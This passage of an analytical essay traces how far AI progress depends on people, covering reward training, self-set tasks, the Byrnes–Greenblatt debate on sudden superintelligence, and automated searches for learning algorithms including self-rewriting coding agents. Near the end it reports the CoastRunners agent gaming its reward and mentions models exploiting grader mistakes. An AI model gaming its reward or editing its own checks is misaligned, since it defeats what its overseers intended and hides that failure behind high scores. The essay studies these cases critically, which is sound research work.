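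Chance could account for part of this turnover. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256 attempts. A second experiment is more persuasive. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. Because there were no correct answers to reinforce, the training could only steer the model away from wrong ones.

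The order of training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reward training to a model that had already studied correct solutions to the same questions and to one straight from pretraining. The first then solved slightly fewer questions when allowed 32 attempts at each. The second solved more, both in a single attempt and in 32, perhaps because it still had solutions to discover. But 32 attempts is a small number for this dispute, because Yue's base models sometimes needed hundreds to overtake the reward-trained ones.

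A model may also fail a problem because it runs out of space before it finishes. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counted a gain as new knowledge only if the base model had finished eight attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. Even this standard is generous, since a model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time would fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time. Such gains were still rare, according to the paper's subtitle, *Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach*.

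The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes that reward training mostly improves selection among answers on problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability. This middle position fits the experiments better than either extreme. But most of the experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they don't establish how much reward training adds to leading models.

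The dispute is partly about how rarely a model can succeed at a task and still count as already having the ability. Yue and colleagues granted that, with an astronomical number of attempts, random tokens would contain the right answer. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could likewise have played a brilliant game by accident, and nobody would say that its training had added nothing. In Yue's experiments, the base models usually needed at most hundreds of attempts, and occasionally a couple of thousand, so it is fair to say that they already had much of the ability.

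However, a base model might occasionally produce a solution that nobody has written down, and a reliable checker could reward it. Yue's result is good evidence that reward training depends on pretraining, but it doesn't show that people must already know the answers.

### The same method at a trillion parameters

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied R1-Zero's approach to a base model with a trillion parameters. After the first stage of reward training, the model scored 84.2 per cent on the 2026 AIME, compared with 65.3 per cent for a 104-billion-parameter model given the same kind of training.

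The researchers then had the large model write its own worked solutions. They kept its shortest correct answers, asked it to remove redundant passages, and trained the original base model on the edited answers. The score rose to 88.1 per cent, and another round of reward training took it to 92.5. A model can evidently learn from its own writing if something reliable filters out the mistakes.

Tang and colleagues suggested that each side of the dispute is right about a different period of training. They proposed that training begins with a "discovery" phase, which extends the range of problems the model can solve, and continues with a longer "sharpening" phase within that range. But they described the discoveries as "dormant pathways" and thought that a model's existing knowledge strictly limits how far it can explore. So they too saw reward training as bringing out something that pretraining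 left in the model.

The failures they report are at least as relevant to the idea of a system that improves unaided. One piece of software generated the answers and another trained the model, and the two calculated slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. In tests on the smaller model, the differences grew until training collapsed, within about 800 steps. An existing remedy only postponed the collapse to about step 2,700. The reward also crashed when the researchers removed a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model.

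People found and corrected these faults, and they replaced the training problems with harder ones after 2,800 steps. When the answers became too varied for simple matching, they used another language model to compare each answer with a reference. DeepSeek had avoided using a neural network to grade reasoning tasks, because a model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

### Absolute Zero

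R1-Zero and Ring-Zero still learned from questions that people had assembled. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove those too. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, starts from a pretrained model, which then sets its own tasks and solves them.

Each task has a short computer program, an input and the resulting output. One of the three is missing, and the model has to supply it. For example, if the program squares a number and adds 1, the input 3 gives the output 10.

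| Type of task | What the model sees | What it must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 3 | The output, 10 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 10 | An input that gives 10 |
| Induction | Examples of inputs and outputs | A program that fits them |

Training repeats this loop:

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one.
2. A code executor, which is ordinary software that runs Python programs, checks that the new program works and finds the correct output.
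3. The model attempts the task several times, and the executor marks the answers.
4. The model receives one reward for its answers and another for its choice of task. Training adjusts the same network for both roles.

The reward for setting a task is 0 if all attempts succeed or all fail. Otherwise it is 1 minus the share of successes. With eight attempts, the reward is 7/8 for a task the model solves once, 1/2 for one it solves four times, and 1/8 for one it solves seven times. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks the model can solve, although Zhao and colleagues described it as favouring moderate difficulty. The tasks get harder as the model improves, as in self-play.

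The system practised only on code, but it also improved at mathematics. Two versions with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points on average across mathematics tests. Models given ordinary reward training on human-selected programming problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics. On a combined average for mathematics and code, the system beat earlier models trained from the base model by 1.8 points, although some of those had used tens of thousands of human-selected examples. Larger models benefited more, with gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

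This is strong evidence that people don't need to write the practice questions, at least in programming. It doesn't show whether the system acquired new abilities or became more reliable at using old ones, because either would raise an average score. Its mathematical ability probably came largely from pretraining, since the training loop included no ordinary mathematics problems.

"Zero data" therefore describes only the last stage of training. People had also chosen the three types of task, written the reward formulas and supplied Python. Python determines what a program does as strictly as the rules of Go determine the effect of a move, so the training loop has the kind of perfect check that Kambhampati thought most real tasks lack.

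The loop's design allows it to repeat indefinitely, as Zhao and colleagues wrote, but their experiments don't establish that the gains would continue. Progress could stop if the model kept proposing tasks that earned it high rewards but taught it nothing useful outside programming. The collapses during Ring-Zero's development are a further reason for caution, though Ring-Zero is a different system with a fixed supply of questions.

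### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect to go much further. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reports that their April 2025 essay on the "Era of Experience" predicted AI agents would gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience, which would eventually far exceed the human data behind today's systems. These agents would use an internal model of the world to predict the consequences of their actions, and would keep learning for months or years.

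Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided a remarkable shortcut, and self-learning to a renewable source. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports the comparison from an interview with *WIRED*. The comparison fits the experiments of 2025 and 2026 quite well, because every one of them used human data before switching to self-learning, but it doesn't show that a system could start without human data.

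Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent would have to keep learning from the world itself. If they are right, a loop like Absolute Zero's will not lead to general intelligence, however well it works on code. Real experience also arrives slowly because experiments and businesses take time, so learning this way would be harder to compress into a few days than 4.9 million games of Go.

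Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company's press release on Morningstar, *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, gives its mission as "to make first contact with superintelligence". Silver wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In April 2026 the company announced $1.1 billion in initial funding. The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence* put its value at $5.1 billion and observed that investors in such companies are paying for a researcher's record and the chance of a breakthrough, because the companies have no capabilities to value yet. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that it had seven co-founders by September.

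Sequoia Capital, one of Ineffable Intelligence's main investors, cited Go to explain its confidence. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* credits removing human games with raising AlphaGo's rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. This overstates the effect of self-play, because much of the gain came from AlphaGo Zero's better network design.

Ineffable Intelligence does not appear to have published a technical result. FutureSearch's *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026) found no research papers, and nothing technical on the company's website beyond an introductory note from January 2026. In another forecast, FutureSearch estimated a median date of February 2028 for a first public paper, result or demonstration, and thought the most likely subject was games or simulated environments.

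Ineffable Intelligence may become the best available test of Byrnes's claim that a system that does not imitate people could surpass them. Its silence so far is weak evidence either way, because his argument predicts a long unimpressive period and a failed project would look the same. Byrnes imagined training on something like a single gaming graphics card, whereas Silver has already raised more than a billion dollars for the company and arranged to use Google's data centres.

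### What people still supplied

The premise about data is weaker now than it was for the language models of a few years ago. In the last stage of training, people no longer have to demonstrate how to reason, and they don't have to write the questions if a computer can check the answers. Defenders of the dependence argument can fairly reply that every successful language system discussed here was first trained on an enormous record of human thought. AlphaZero learned without such a record, but only in board games.

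As human examples become less necessary, a reliable way to check the model's answers becomes more important. Guo and colleagues expected models trained with rewards to surpass people on any task with a reliable checker, but acknowledged that one is hard to build for some tasks, such as writing. For those tasks, DeepSeek still used human-annotated answers and limited reward training to a few hundred steps.

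| What people supplied | AlphaZero | R1-Zero | Ring-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Win the game | Correct answers in the right layout | Correct answers in the right layout | Correct answers, and tasks of useful difficulty |
| Text for pretraining | None | Web pages and e-books | A pretrained model | A pretrained model |
| Worked solutions for reward training | None | None | None | None |
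| Practice questions | None; it played its own games | A large collection | A collection, later replaced by a harder one | None; it wrote its own, of three set types |
| Judge | Rules of the game | Known answers and software tests | Known answers, later with a language model to compare them | Python |
| Learning algorithm | Designed by people | Designed by people | Designed by people | Designed by people |
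| Decision to run it | Made by people | Made by people | Made by people | Made by people |

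## 2020 to 2026: the search for better learning algorithms, by people and by machines

People designed the learning algorithms of AlphaZero, R1-Zero, Ring-Zero and Absolute Zero. Byrnes thinks the learning algorithm matters more than data or computing power, and that somebody will eventually find one far better than those behind language models. Since 2020 researchers have also built programs that search for learning algorithms, with some success.

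### What Byrnes expects from a better algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes takes the brain as proof that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and guesses that getting from the first impressive system built on that core to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. Economists expect people to do a lot of work to fit an AI system to a new job such as industrial design, and many AI researchers expect other AI systems to do that work. Byrnes expects it to be unnecessary, because a system with the core would learn the job itself, as people do. Eight billion people share basically one brain design, and a person who wants to become an industrial designer learns how.

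His test for a language model is whether it could plan a company, found it and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He thinks language models will never do this, whatever training or tools developers add.

He also points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language to copy create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language. A language model trained on text without grammar would not start to produce grammar. This is a fair point about pretraining, which rewards a model only for predicting its text. It is weaker against reinforcement learning, since AlphaGo Zero found corner sequences that no human had played.

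Byrnes expects the new algorithm to need less than a thousandth of the computing used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need at least 23 days to do that many. That roughly fits his guess that training from a random start to adult human level would take a couple of weeks. But the factor of a thousand comes from his view of what the brain computes, which other people dispute.

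He puts the time between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligent at two years or less. A single training run might even pass both points within a week.

Byrnes's forecast does not depend on AI systems speeding up AI research. He explains why with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the difficulty rises tenfold while AI researchers multiply the effort a hundredfold, progress becomes ten times as fast. The same happens if the effort stays constant and a new algorithm makes improvement ten times easier, which is the case Byrnes expects.

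One objection is that companies have spent billions of dollars on AI and would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs in very profitable technologies could seldom have come many years earlier, but he notes that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, yet its proof could turn out to be short. These examples show that a simple idea can be hard to find, but not that intelligence depends on one.

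### Whether weaker versions would give warning

Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher whose estimate of AlphaGo Zero's progress appears above, wrote the most detailed reply to the essay. Like Christiano, he expects weaker versions to come first. Somebody with far more chips should be able to train a less efficient version long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. He expects that less efficient version to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before the graphics card version is possible.

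Byrnes answered that weaker versions will exist but will do nothing that language models can't already do, so hardly anyone will care.

Another reader argued from evolution that much of the work might remain when the new system first does something impressive. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps immediately, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations, each useful by itself. If there are 20, researchers might find a few, build an impressive system, and then need years to find the rest. The reader admitted that one of the 20 could provide most of the benefit.

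A third reader thought the order of discovery might matter. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but somebody who copied a modern engine part by part might have nothing that ran until the last part was in place. Researchers who copy the brain could get a sudden result in the same way. This assumes they will copy it closely, though, and most AI researchers are not trying to.

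Greenblatt also suggested combining the new algorithm with imitation. Even if the brain makes little use of imitation, engineers could train a brain-like system on human text, which would make it useful sooner and its rise more gradual. Byrnes doubted that this would help. When a person hears something she doesn't understand, she says "huh?", and he thought a mechanism that made her repeat it instead would hinder her learning. Greenblatt replied that people learn a great deal from one another, and that engineers only need some way to use human data, whether or not it resembles the brain's.

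Byrnes then compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Those programs played fairly well with human help until a better method overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison supports his own position. If it holds, language models will do a large share of human work before the new method arrives, and the new method will need a year or two and a great deal of computing to surpass the best people. Byrnes, by contrast, had predicted that superintelligence would appear in a world much like today's.

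Their other disagreement is about efficiency. Greenblatt expects the first useful version to need perhaps a thousand times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Closing that gap would require about ten doublings of efficiency, which would take five years at a hypothetical rate of one every six months, or 20 months at one every two months. He noted that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to develop that core into present systems.

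Byrnes thinks the doublings would come quickly because engineers who understood the brain in outline could look up the details in the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have already published. In a July 2026 note, he added that the long series of efficiency gains in language models came from their dependence on data and computing power. He said these gains would not recur with a brain-like algorithm, though nobody can check this until one exists.

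Greenblatt expects the rise to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade. His range overlaps with Byrnes's estimate of two years or less. They disagree more about how much people would see beforehand, which matters more for safety. If Byrnes is right, developers will have little chance to test anything similar to the dangerous system before they build it.

### Learning after training ends

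*Foom & Doom 1* asserts without argument that language models will never reach superintelligence. Byrnes has since given as a reason that they cannot keep learning.

A developer normally freezes a model's parameters before releasing it. The model can use what a person tells it in a conversation, but its parameters do not change. Continual learning means adding new knowledge and skills over time without losing the old ones. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, this is difficult because a network spreads what it has learned across all its parameters, so training it on something new can overwrite what it knew before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The brain seems to avoid it by storing new memories quickly in one region, the hippocampus, while the cortex changes slowly.

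Developers have several ways around the problem. They can mix old training data with the new, let the model search a database, or lengthen the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. Another method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of parameters in a layer contains about 16.8 million numbers. The addition can be the product of two smaller tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. Low-rank adaptation works well for small adjustments but not for large new skills.

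Byrnes argues that none of these methods amounts to learning as people do it. He says no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, because the expert has spent 20 years learning to understand such notes. He proposes training a language model on text with everything about linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. His reason is that the concepts of linear algebra build on one another, and a model with frozen weights has to work them all out again, in a fixed number of layers, for each token it produces.

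One reader replied that a model can write down what it has worked out and read it back. These notes carry the last layer's result back to the first, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that are especially easy for it to use later. Byrnes answered that such notes are only more textbook material, which the model would still have to understand from the beginning.

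Nobody has run the experiment. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are indirect evidence. With its parameters frozen, Astra learned unfamiliar games by writing itself notes, which shows that notes can support some new learning. But the rules of a small game do not build on one another as deeply as the concepts of linear algebra do, so Byrnes could still be right about whole fields of knowledge.

Another reader proposed that a million copies of a model could each gather a week of experience, which developers would then use to train the next model, so the family of models would keep learning even though no single model did. Byrnes thought errors would build up, because each model would learn its predecessor's mistakes and add its own. Ring-Zero did improve by training on its own edited solutions, but the researchers had known answers they could use to remove the wrong ones. A model that trains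 on a very large, unfiltered random sample of its own output already predicts that output as well as possible, so on average the training leaves it unchanged. Byrnes's objection is strongest in subjects where answers can't be checked reliably. He added that people developed mathematics for thousands of years without software to verify their proofs.

In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes said that if he had made a forecast, he would probably have been surprised by how much language models could now do. He no longer says they will "plateau", since they may keep improving at many things, but he still expects them to do worse the further a task is from their training data. His example was a complicated programming language that he had invented over a year and never put on the internet. He guessed that he would use it better than a leading coding agent would. Testing this would be much cheaper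 than running the linear algebra test.

Researchers are working on the problem directly. According to the publication Transformer, Google's Titans design adds a small memory network that changes its own parameters whenever something unexpected happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, gives a model some parameters that change quickly and others that change slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, did better than standard transformers on several tests. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests measured its memory, not whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the method probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". The paper's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that the method was enough.

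Other researchers doubt that the problem matters so much. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger systems with the existing workarounds to become indistinguishable from systems that learn the way people do. If he is right, continual learning is not the missing core of intelligence, and ordinary development will close the gap Byrnes describes.

Solving the problem would create a danger even without a jump to superintelligence. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out that safety tests done before a model's release may no longer be valid if it keeps learning afterwards. Byrnes makes the same point about his brain-like system, which might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later.

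### How soon a new method could arrive

People who think language models are a dead end often conclude that general AI is far away. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander argued that this does not follow. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than another *x* years is

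*t* / (*t* + *x*)

The chance is one half when *x* equals *t*. Setting the formula to 0.75 gives *x* = *t*/3, the time within which there is a 25 per cent chance of a change. The transformer was nine years old, so there would be a 25 per cent chance of an equally important discovery within three years. Modern deep learning was 16 years old by his count, which gives about five years.

The calculation is a reasonable reply to anyone sure that nothing will happen soon, but it is a weak forecast because it uses only the age of the present method, not the state of research. It also estimates when the next discovery as important as the transformer will come, and general intelligence might need several such discoveries or none. In 2025 Byrnes guessed, from his own view of the research, that the new method would probably take 5 to 25 years.

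Alexander also expects a new method to start at the level where language models stop improving, and to improve at about the same rate. He thinks large companies will not risk much on alternatives while larger models keep getting better. If larger models stop getting better, the companies will try the ideas already available and put all their computing power into the best one. Progress would then stay on trend, without the jump Byrnes fears. But if large companies neglect the alternatives, researchers with small experimental models will explore them instead, and Byrnes expects the discovery to come from such researchers.

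### AutoML-Zero: learning algorithms from basic arithmetic

The question of whether a program, rather than a person, can find better ways to learn goes back to Lenat's EURISKO. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) had a computer assemble complete learning algorithms from 65 simple operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a list of numbers by a single number. They chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school and left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

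Each candidate is a program with three parts. This simplified example learns to predict a number from two inputs.

| Part | When it runs | Instructions in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Once, at the start | Set two weights to 0 and the step size to 0.1 |
| Predict | For every example | Multiply each input by its weight and add the results |
| Learn | After each training example | Subtract the prediction from the right answer, multiply by the step size, multiply each input by the result, and add these amounts to the weights |

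Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2 and the right answer is 3. The first prediction is 0, so the error is 3. Multiplying the error by the step size, 0.1, gives 0.3. The weights change by 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the next prediction is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.5, which halves the error. This is a simple case of gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all neural networks. Without the step size, the weights would become 3 and 6, the prediction would jump to 15, and each further attempt would miss by more.

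Because one missing instruction can ruin a program, good ones are rare. Real and colleagues found that even for a trivial task they could be as scarce as one in 10¹². Their software could test up to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core. With 1,000 cores, random guessing would take about 28 hours on average to find one such program, and it would be hopeless for harder tasks.

They therefore used evolution. The search began with a population of empty programs and repeated these steps:

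1. Remove the oldest program.
2. Pick some of the others at random, usually ten, and copy the one that learns best.
3. Usually change the copy at random, by adding or removing an instruction, rewriting one of the three parts, or altering a detail such as a constant.
4. Add the copy to the population.

A program's score depended on how well it predicted new examples after training. In the first experiments, the right answers came from randomly set neural networks, and the search produced a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. These tasks suited neural networks by design, so the researchers next searched for programs that could distinguish two kinds of small photograph. The evolved programs did better than a simple neural network trained by gradient descent, and this advantage carried over to other image collections. They used several techniques that people had also developed,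 such as averaging the weights from different moments in training.

When the researchers started from an existing algorithm, evolution adapted it to the task. When there was little data, evolution added something like dropout, which hides part of the information during training so that the network cannot simply memorise examples. When training had to be short, evolution made the learning steps smaller over time.

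This is evidence that a mostly blind search can find a compact learning algorithm. Nobody built gradients into the program. But people chose the tasks, the score, the operations and the three-part structure, which follows the standard way of training a model on labelled examples. The algorithms it found were also already known, or close variants of known ones. Real and colleagues cited Lenat's work as an early attempt to find programs that improve themselves, but they dropped the self-improvement requirement. Their search looked for learning algorithms without changing its own method.

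### A better rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a rule determines how a system changes after it receives a reward. One common rule compares the system's current prediction with its prediction a little later, as Samuel's checkers program did with delta. People worked out these rules by hand over many years. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) described it as an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic ideas.

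Five years later a DeepMind group with some of the same members reported a machine-made learning rule that beat the human-designed ones. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which learned at two levels, in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. A population of agents learned to play many games with the current rule, while the method adjusted the rule so that agents using it would earn more reward.

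*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the first rule, Disco57, scored 13.86 on Atari video games, averaged over the middle half of the results. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that random play counts as 0 and a human tester as 1. Every earlier hand-designed rule had scored lower on this test.

The learning rule Disco57 also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three game environments that had played no part in its discovery. A second rule, Disco103, came from a more varied set of environments and did better still. AlphaZero's chess network could not play Go, but a learning rule can carry over to new games even when the player it produces cannot.

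The agents also learned to predict things that nobody had specified. Oh and colleagues found that some predictions were about large rewards in the near future, and others were about how uncertain the agent's own choices would soon become. They suggested that automated methods may lead the design of reinforcement-learning algorithms in the future.

Samuel had told Burck that people would have to show a machine how to change its own rules, and would need to understand more than the machine to do so. DeepMind's researchers showed the machine how to search, but they did not know what rule it would find. The rewards still came from the games, whose makers had decided what earned points. The rule improved with more environments and computing, which suggests that the best learning algorithm is not within easy reach of a small group with little hardware.

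### AlphaEvolve

Random changes usually ruin a program, as Lenat and Brown found with EURISKO. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that reduces this problem by having a language model propose the changes. The model was trained on a great deal of human code, so its changes make sense much more often than random ones do. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each representing a possible solution to a problem, and the language model writes altered versions of some of the better ones. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores the new versions, and the best are added to the population.

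AlphaEvolve has produced new mathematical constructions, and researchers have used it to show that certain optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes its use on learning methods for games in which players cannot see everything, such as poker. A standard algorithm for these games keeps a total, called regret, of how much better each option would have done than the program's actual choices. It then plays the options in proportion to their regret, so if raising has a regret of 3 and calling has a regret of 1, the program raises three times out of four. AlphaEvolve found a new variant that changes how much old results count according to how unstable they have been. The new algorithms beat the best existing ones, and their mechanisms were not intuitive to people.

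These are improvements to a family of algorithms that people had invented, measured by a score that people had chosen. Setting up the search also takes considerable work. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a programmer has to write task-specific instructions, supply a first program and build the evaluator. *Fully homomorphic encryption* means calculating with data while they remain encrypted.

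*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) examined how experts use AlphaEvolve for mathematics. The experts often did not know exactly what to ask for at first. They spent many months running experiments, finding constraints they had left unstated, and changing the reward to steer the system towards valid solutions. Mathematicians can correct a mistaken request after reading the result, but Wiener was worried about cases where a mistake could not be corrected.

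### Programs that rewrite themselves

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program it receives. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a program that could improve itself, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would help. In practice, such proofs are almost never possible for complicated programs.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaced proof with testing. The system is a coding agent, a language model in a harness that lets it read and edit software. It repeats this cycle:

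1. It chooses one or more agents from an archive.
2. Each chosen agent edits a copy of its own code, for example to change its tools or the way it works through a task.
3. The system tests the new agents on programming tasks.
4. It adds the new agents that still work to the archive and discards the rest.

The archive lets the search return to older versions that did not look best at the time, whereas Samuel's checkers program followed a single line of improvement and sometimes got stuck.

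An agent that becomes better at programming may also become better at editing itself, which is the loop Good and Yudkowsky had in mind. The loop is incomplete here because the agent changes its harness but not the language model inside it. The system also cannot change the procedure that chooses agents and maintains the archive; its developers left that ability for future work.

Later systems have changed more of the self-improvement loop. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. Suppose agent A solves 40 per cent of the tasks and its altered copies average 35 per cent, while agent B solves 30 per cent and its copies average 45 per cent. A search based only on each agent's own score would develop A further, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would choose B. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent,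 makes new tools for itself while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and have improved in more than one field as a result.

EURISKO could also edit its own heuristics, and it stalled. The newer systems have an advantage because a language model can write sensible changes in almost any subject. But unlike EURISKO, they are limited by what the model learned in training, however much they change their harness, and retraining a leading model takes far more time and money than editing a few files.

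| System | What it searches | What it found | Who set the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Short programs made of 65 basic operations | Gradient descent and other mostly familiar techniques | Researchers chose the prediction tasks |
| DeepMind's Disco rules | Rules for learning from reward | Rules that beat hand-designed ones and work on new games | The games' makers decided what earned points |
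| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a problem the user describes | New mathematics and new variants of learning algorithms | The user writes the evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of a coding agent | New versions of the agent | Researchers chose the programming tasks |

### What the searches mean for the sudden-discovery argument

This work most supports the premise that a learning algorithm can be compact enough to discover. An evolutionary search that started from empty programs found gradient descent in a few days of computing. Disco57 also shows that people had not already found the best learning rules, since a machine found a better one. Neither result shows that general intelligence has a compact core. Gradient descent is simple, but turning it into a useful language model took decades of engineering and an enormous amount of text.

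Language models cannot yet learn continually as people do, which also gives some support to the claim that they lack something important. It is much less clear that they need a new foundation to gain this ability. Memory modules, notes and frequent retraining might provide enough of it, and Astra's success with new games suggests that frozen models can learn more from their context than many critics assumed.

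These searches offer little evidence that a small group could discover a better learning algorithm cheaply. AutoML-Zero ran on ordinary processor cores, but it mostly rediscovered what people already knew. DeepMind ran the searches that found something new, using either many game environments and a great deal of computing or a language model that was very expensive to train. Once such a rule is public, a small group can use it, as KataGo's developer did with the methods of AlphaGo Zero. Many people could therefore have a powerful method soon after its discovery, even if the discovery was expensive.

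None of these searches tests whether the decisive system would look unimpressive until shortly before it surpassed people. Each one improved a score that its developers were watching, so they could see the progress. A brain-like system might develop differently, but the evidence so far is Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero, though Go programs took many years to go from amateur to superhuman play.

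The dependence argument holds up better as a claim that AI systems need people to prompt them than as a claim that they need people's knowledge. In every case, people asked for a better method and decided what would count as better, but they did not have to know the answer. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself because its developers built it to do so. A stronger challenge would be a system that people had trained for some other purpose and that began searching for a better way to learn without being told to. Induction heads are a small example of a learning method that nobody requested, but they arose from training, not from a search by the model. Byrnes's forecast does not require such a system, because plenty of people are already looking for the algorithm he fears.

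## 2016 to 2026: harm from capable systems that follow a given goal

Samuel was reassured that people set a machine's goals, whereas Wiener feared that a fast machine would act on a bad goal before anyone could correct it. Wiener had only thought experiments, but researchers have since reported real cases.

### The boat-racing agent

In 2016 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play the speedboat game CoastRunners, as Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. OpenAI wanted the agent to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward and assumed that an agent that scored highly would also race well.

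The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each target is worth 100 points. A boat that follows the course hits 30 targets in three minutes and earns 1,000 points a minute. A boat that stays in the lagoon hits three targets every 12 seconds and earns 1,500 points a minute. Training favours the lagoon because the reward doesn't depend on whether the boat finishes.

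This is specification gaming, which Samuel had foreseen and blocked in his checkers program. Designers choose a reward because they can measure it and it usually rises with what they want. A weak learner may find only behaviour that improves both. A stronger learner tries more possibilities, so it is more likely to find behaviour that earns a high reward but gives the designers nothing they want. Better performance on the stated objective can therefore produce a worse result. This does not happen with a program that makes a fixed number of bottles.

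People supplied the objective, game and learning algorithm for the agent steering the boat, and decided to run it. The case therefore fits the dependence argument, but the agent did not do what its makers wanted. The failure harmed nobody, however, and was obvious to anyone watching.

### Agency without intelligence

Some philosophers think such systems call for a new category. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, wrote of language models that "we have liberated agency from intelligence". He argued that they process the form of a text without any understanding of its meaning, yet act successfully and improve through learning. People had previously known this kind of agency only in animals, one another, and the gods and spirits they believed in.

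In one of his examples, ChatGPT could not name the only daughter of Laura's mother, but later models solve this puzzle easily. His main claim does not depend on such mistakes, because a system could give the right answer without understanding it.

The problems Floridi listed come from how people make and use these systems. They include copyright disputes, badly paid workers who label disturbing material, and tampering with the data used to train medical systems. This view is close to the claim that AI is no more dangerous than other tools, but unlike ordinary tools, these systems can learn to act more effectively.

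Crook argues in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that this unfamiliar kind of agency creates a risk of its own. People recognise an agent mainly by its body, self-started movement, visible pursuit of goals and consistency over time. Other properties, such as learning, flexibility and parts that work well together, make an agent hard to deal with. A system can have many of these properties but few of the ones by which people recognise an agent.

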